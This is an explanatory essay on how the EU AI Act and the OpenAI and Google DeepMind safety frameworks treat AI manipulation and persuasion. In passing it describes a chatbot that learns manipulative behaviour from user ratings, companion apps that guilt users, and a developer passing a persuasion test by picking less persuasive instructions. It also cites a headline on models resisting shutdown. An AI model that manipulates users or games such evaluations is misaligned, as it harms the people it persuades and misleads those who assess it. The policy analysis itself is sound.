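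The EU's AI Act applies to people who use a system as well as those who sell it, so downloading a model does not exempt someone from it. *European Commission Publishes Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices*, a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss, explains the two relevant bans. Article 5(1)(a) covers subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, and Article 5(1)(b) covers exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation. Both apply only if the system's objective or effect is to materially distort behaviour in a way that is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

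Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* points out that the first ban can apply even when nobody intended to manipulate anyone, because the effect is enough. The ban could therefore cover a chatbot that learned manipulative behavior from user ratings. National authorities enforce the bans, and eucrim's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover.

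The "significant harm" condition protects many useful systems. Without it, a ban on subliminal techniques would also cover one that helps smokers quit. The Commission's guidelines also allow personalised advertising if it complies with Article 5 and other EU law, and companion chatbots designed to be engaging if they don't manipulate or deceive people.

The condition also leaves gaps. A companion app that makes users feel guilty for saying goodbye is manipulating them, but a regulator might struggle to show that a longer conversation caused significant harm. A chatbot that misleads a million people into wasting €10 each does little harm to any one of them. The case would depend on whether the regulator could add up the losses. Slightly shifting many people's votes is even harder to fit under the condition, because no individual voter is obviously harmed.

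The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI has developers assess the risk of harmful manipulation before anyone is harmed. METR's *Safety Security Framework diff* (2025), a template for developers, groups this risk with cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that a draft of the code had made testing for disinformation and threats to democracy voluntary, which concerned some members of the European Parliament.

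### Company thresholds

Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) quotes the definition, which covers models that someone could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour "systematically and substantially" in high-stakes situations. The company tests a new model before its first outside release. If the results reach an alert level, the company assesses how close the model is to the threshold and plans a response. It can publicly release a model that reaches the threshold only after safeguards have reduced the risk to a level it accepts.

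The company still describes this threshold as exploratory. In April 2026 it added lower thresholds, which trigger earlier action, for some other risks but not for manipulation. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis by a member of the research group GovAI, welcomed the lower thresholds but criticised the framework for relying on the company's own judgement, with little external accountability.

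In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the capabilities it tracks under its Preparedness Framework. Under the revised version, it tracks a capability only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with existing tools, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI stated that persuasion did not meet the criteria, without specifying which ones it failed, and that many persuasion risks need solutions from society as a whole. It said it would handle them through its rules for model behaviour, a ban on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

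Goldman and Kahn collected reactions to the downgrade. Oren Etzioni, who founded an organisation that fights manipulated media, called it a mistake given how persuasive language models were becoming. Courtney Radsch of the Brookings Institution objected that OpenAI had ignored context, since persuasion may be far more dangerous to children or to people in authoritarian states. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, complained that OpenAI had not even kept persuasion in its second tier, which covers risks that need more research. But a safety researcher at another organisation found it reasonable to rely on terms of service, because persuasion is hard to test before release and is less clearly harmful than helping someone build a weapon.

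Part of that defence has weakened since then, because several large experiments have measured how far particular models change people's opinions, and Google DeepMind has published the materials for its own tests. But OpenAI's criterion requires tests that closely track the potential for severe harm, and opinion shifts among paid volunteers are a poor guide to what happens in an election.

In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate document to meet legal requirements in the EU and California, and manipulation returned:

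| Document | Harm it is concerned with | Treatment of manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Left out |
| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 | Severe harm, including more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident | Included, but without defined risk levels |
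| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, April 2026 | Severe harm, with some lower thresholds for significant harm | Exploratory threshold |

The change is smaller than it looks, because OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out three levels of capability for cyberattacks but none for manipulation. OpenAI describes its approach to manipulation as at an early stage and still prefers monitoring after release to testing beforehand. In August 2026 it announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework too, but the reasons Constantin reports concern cybersecurity.

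### Limiting the ability or only its misuse

People who want to limit persuasive ability itself can argue that rules against deception don't cover a chatbot that favours one candidate by choosing which true facts to present. Persuasiveness can also rise without anyone intending it. Outsiders learned that GPT-4o had become more persuasive between two versions only because researchers happened to test both. If a company waits for evidence of misuse before acting, millions of people may already be using the model.

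Those who would limit only deceptive or harmful uses can reply that the same persuasive ability has weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories, and that doctors and teachers also want it from AI. Adults are also entitled to hear a strong argument and change their minds. A fixed limit would be hard to apply, since a model's measured effect can depend heavily on its instructions, and a developer could pass the test by choosing instructions that make the model less persuasive.

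Measuring the ability doesn't require limiting it, and it takes nothing away from a doctor or a teacher. At the £12 an hour that Hackenburg and colleagues paid, half an hour from each of 2,000 people would cost

2,000 × 0.5 × £12 = £12,000,

which is trivial for a company that trains frontier models. A high score could lead the developer to watch political accounts more closely, or to investigate what had changed in training, without making the model worse at explaining anything.

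Limiting the ability itself is easier to justify for open-weight models, because the developer can't add monitoring after release. Withholding the weights would keep the most persuasive models under supervision, but it would also deprive the clinic and the honesty researchers of them. Withholding the weights would accomplish little if another developer had already released an equally persuasive model.
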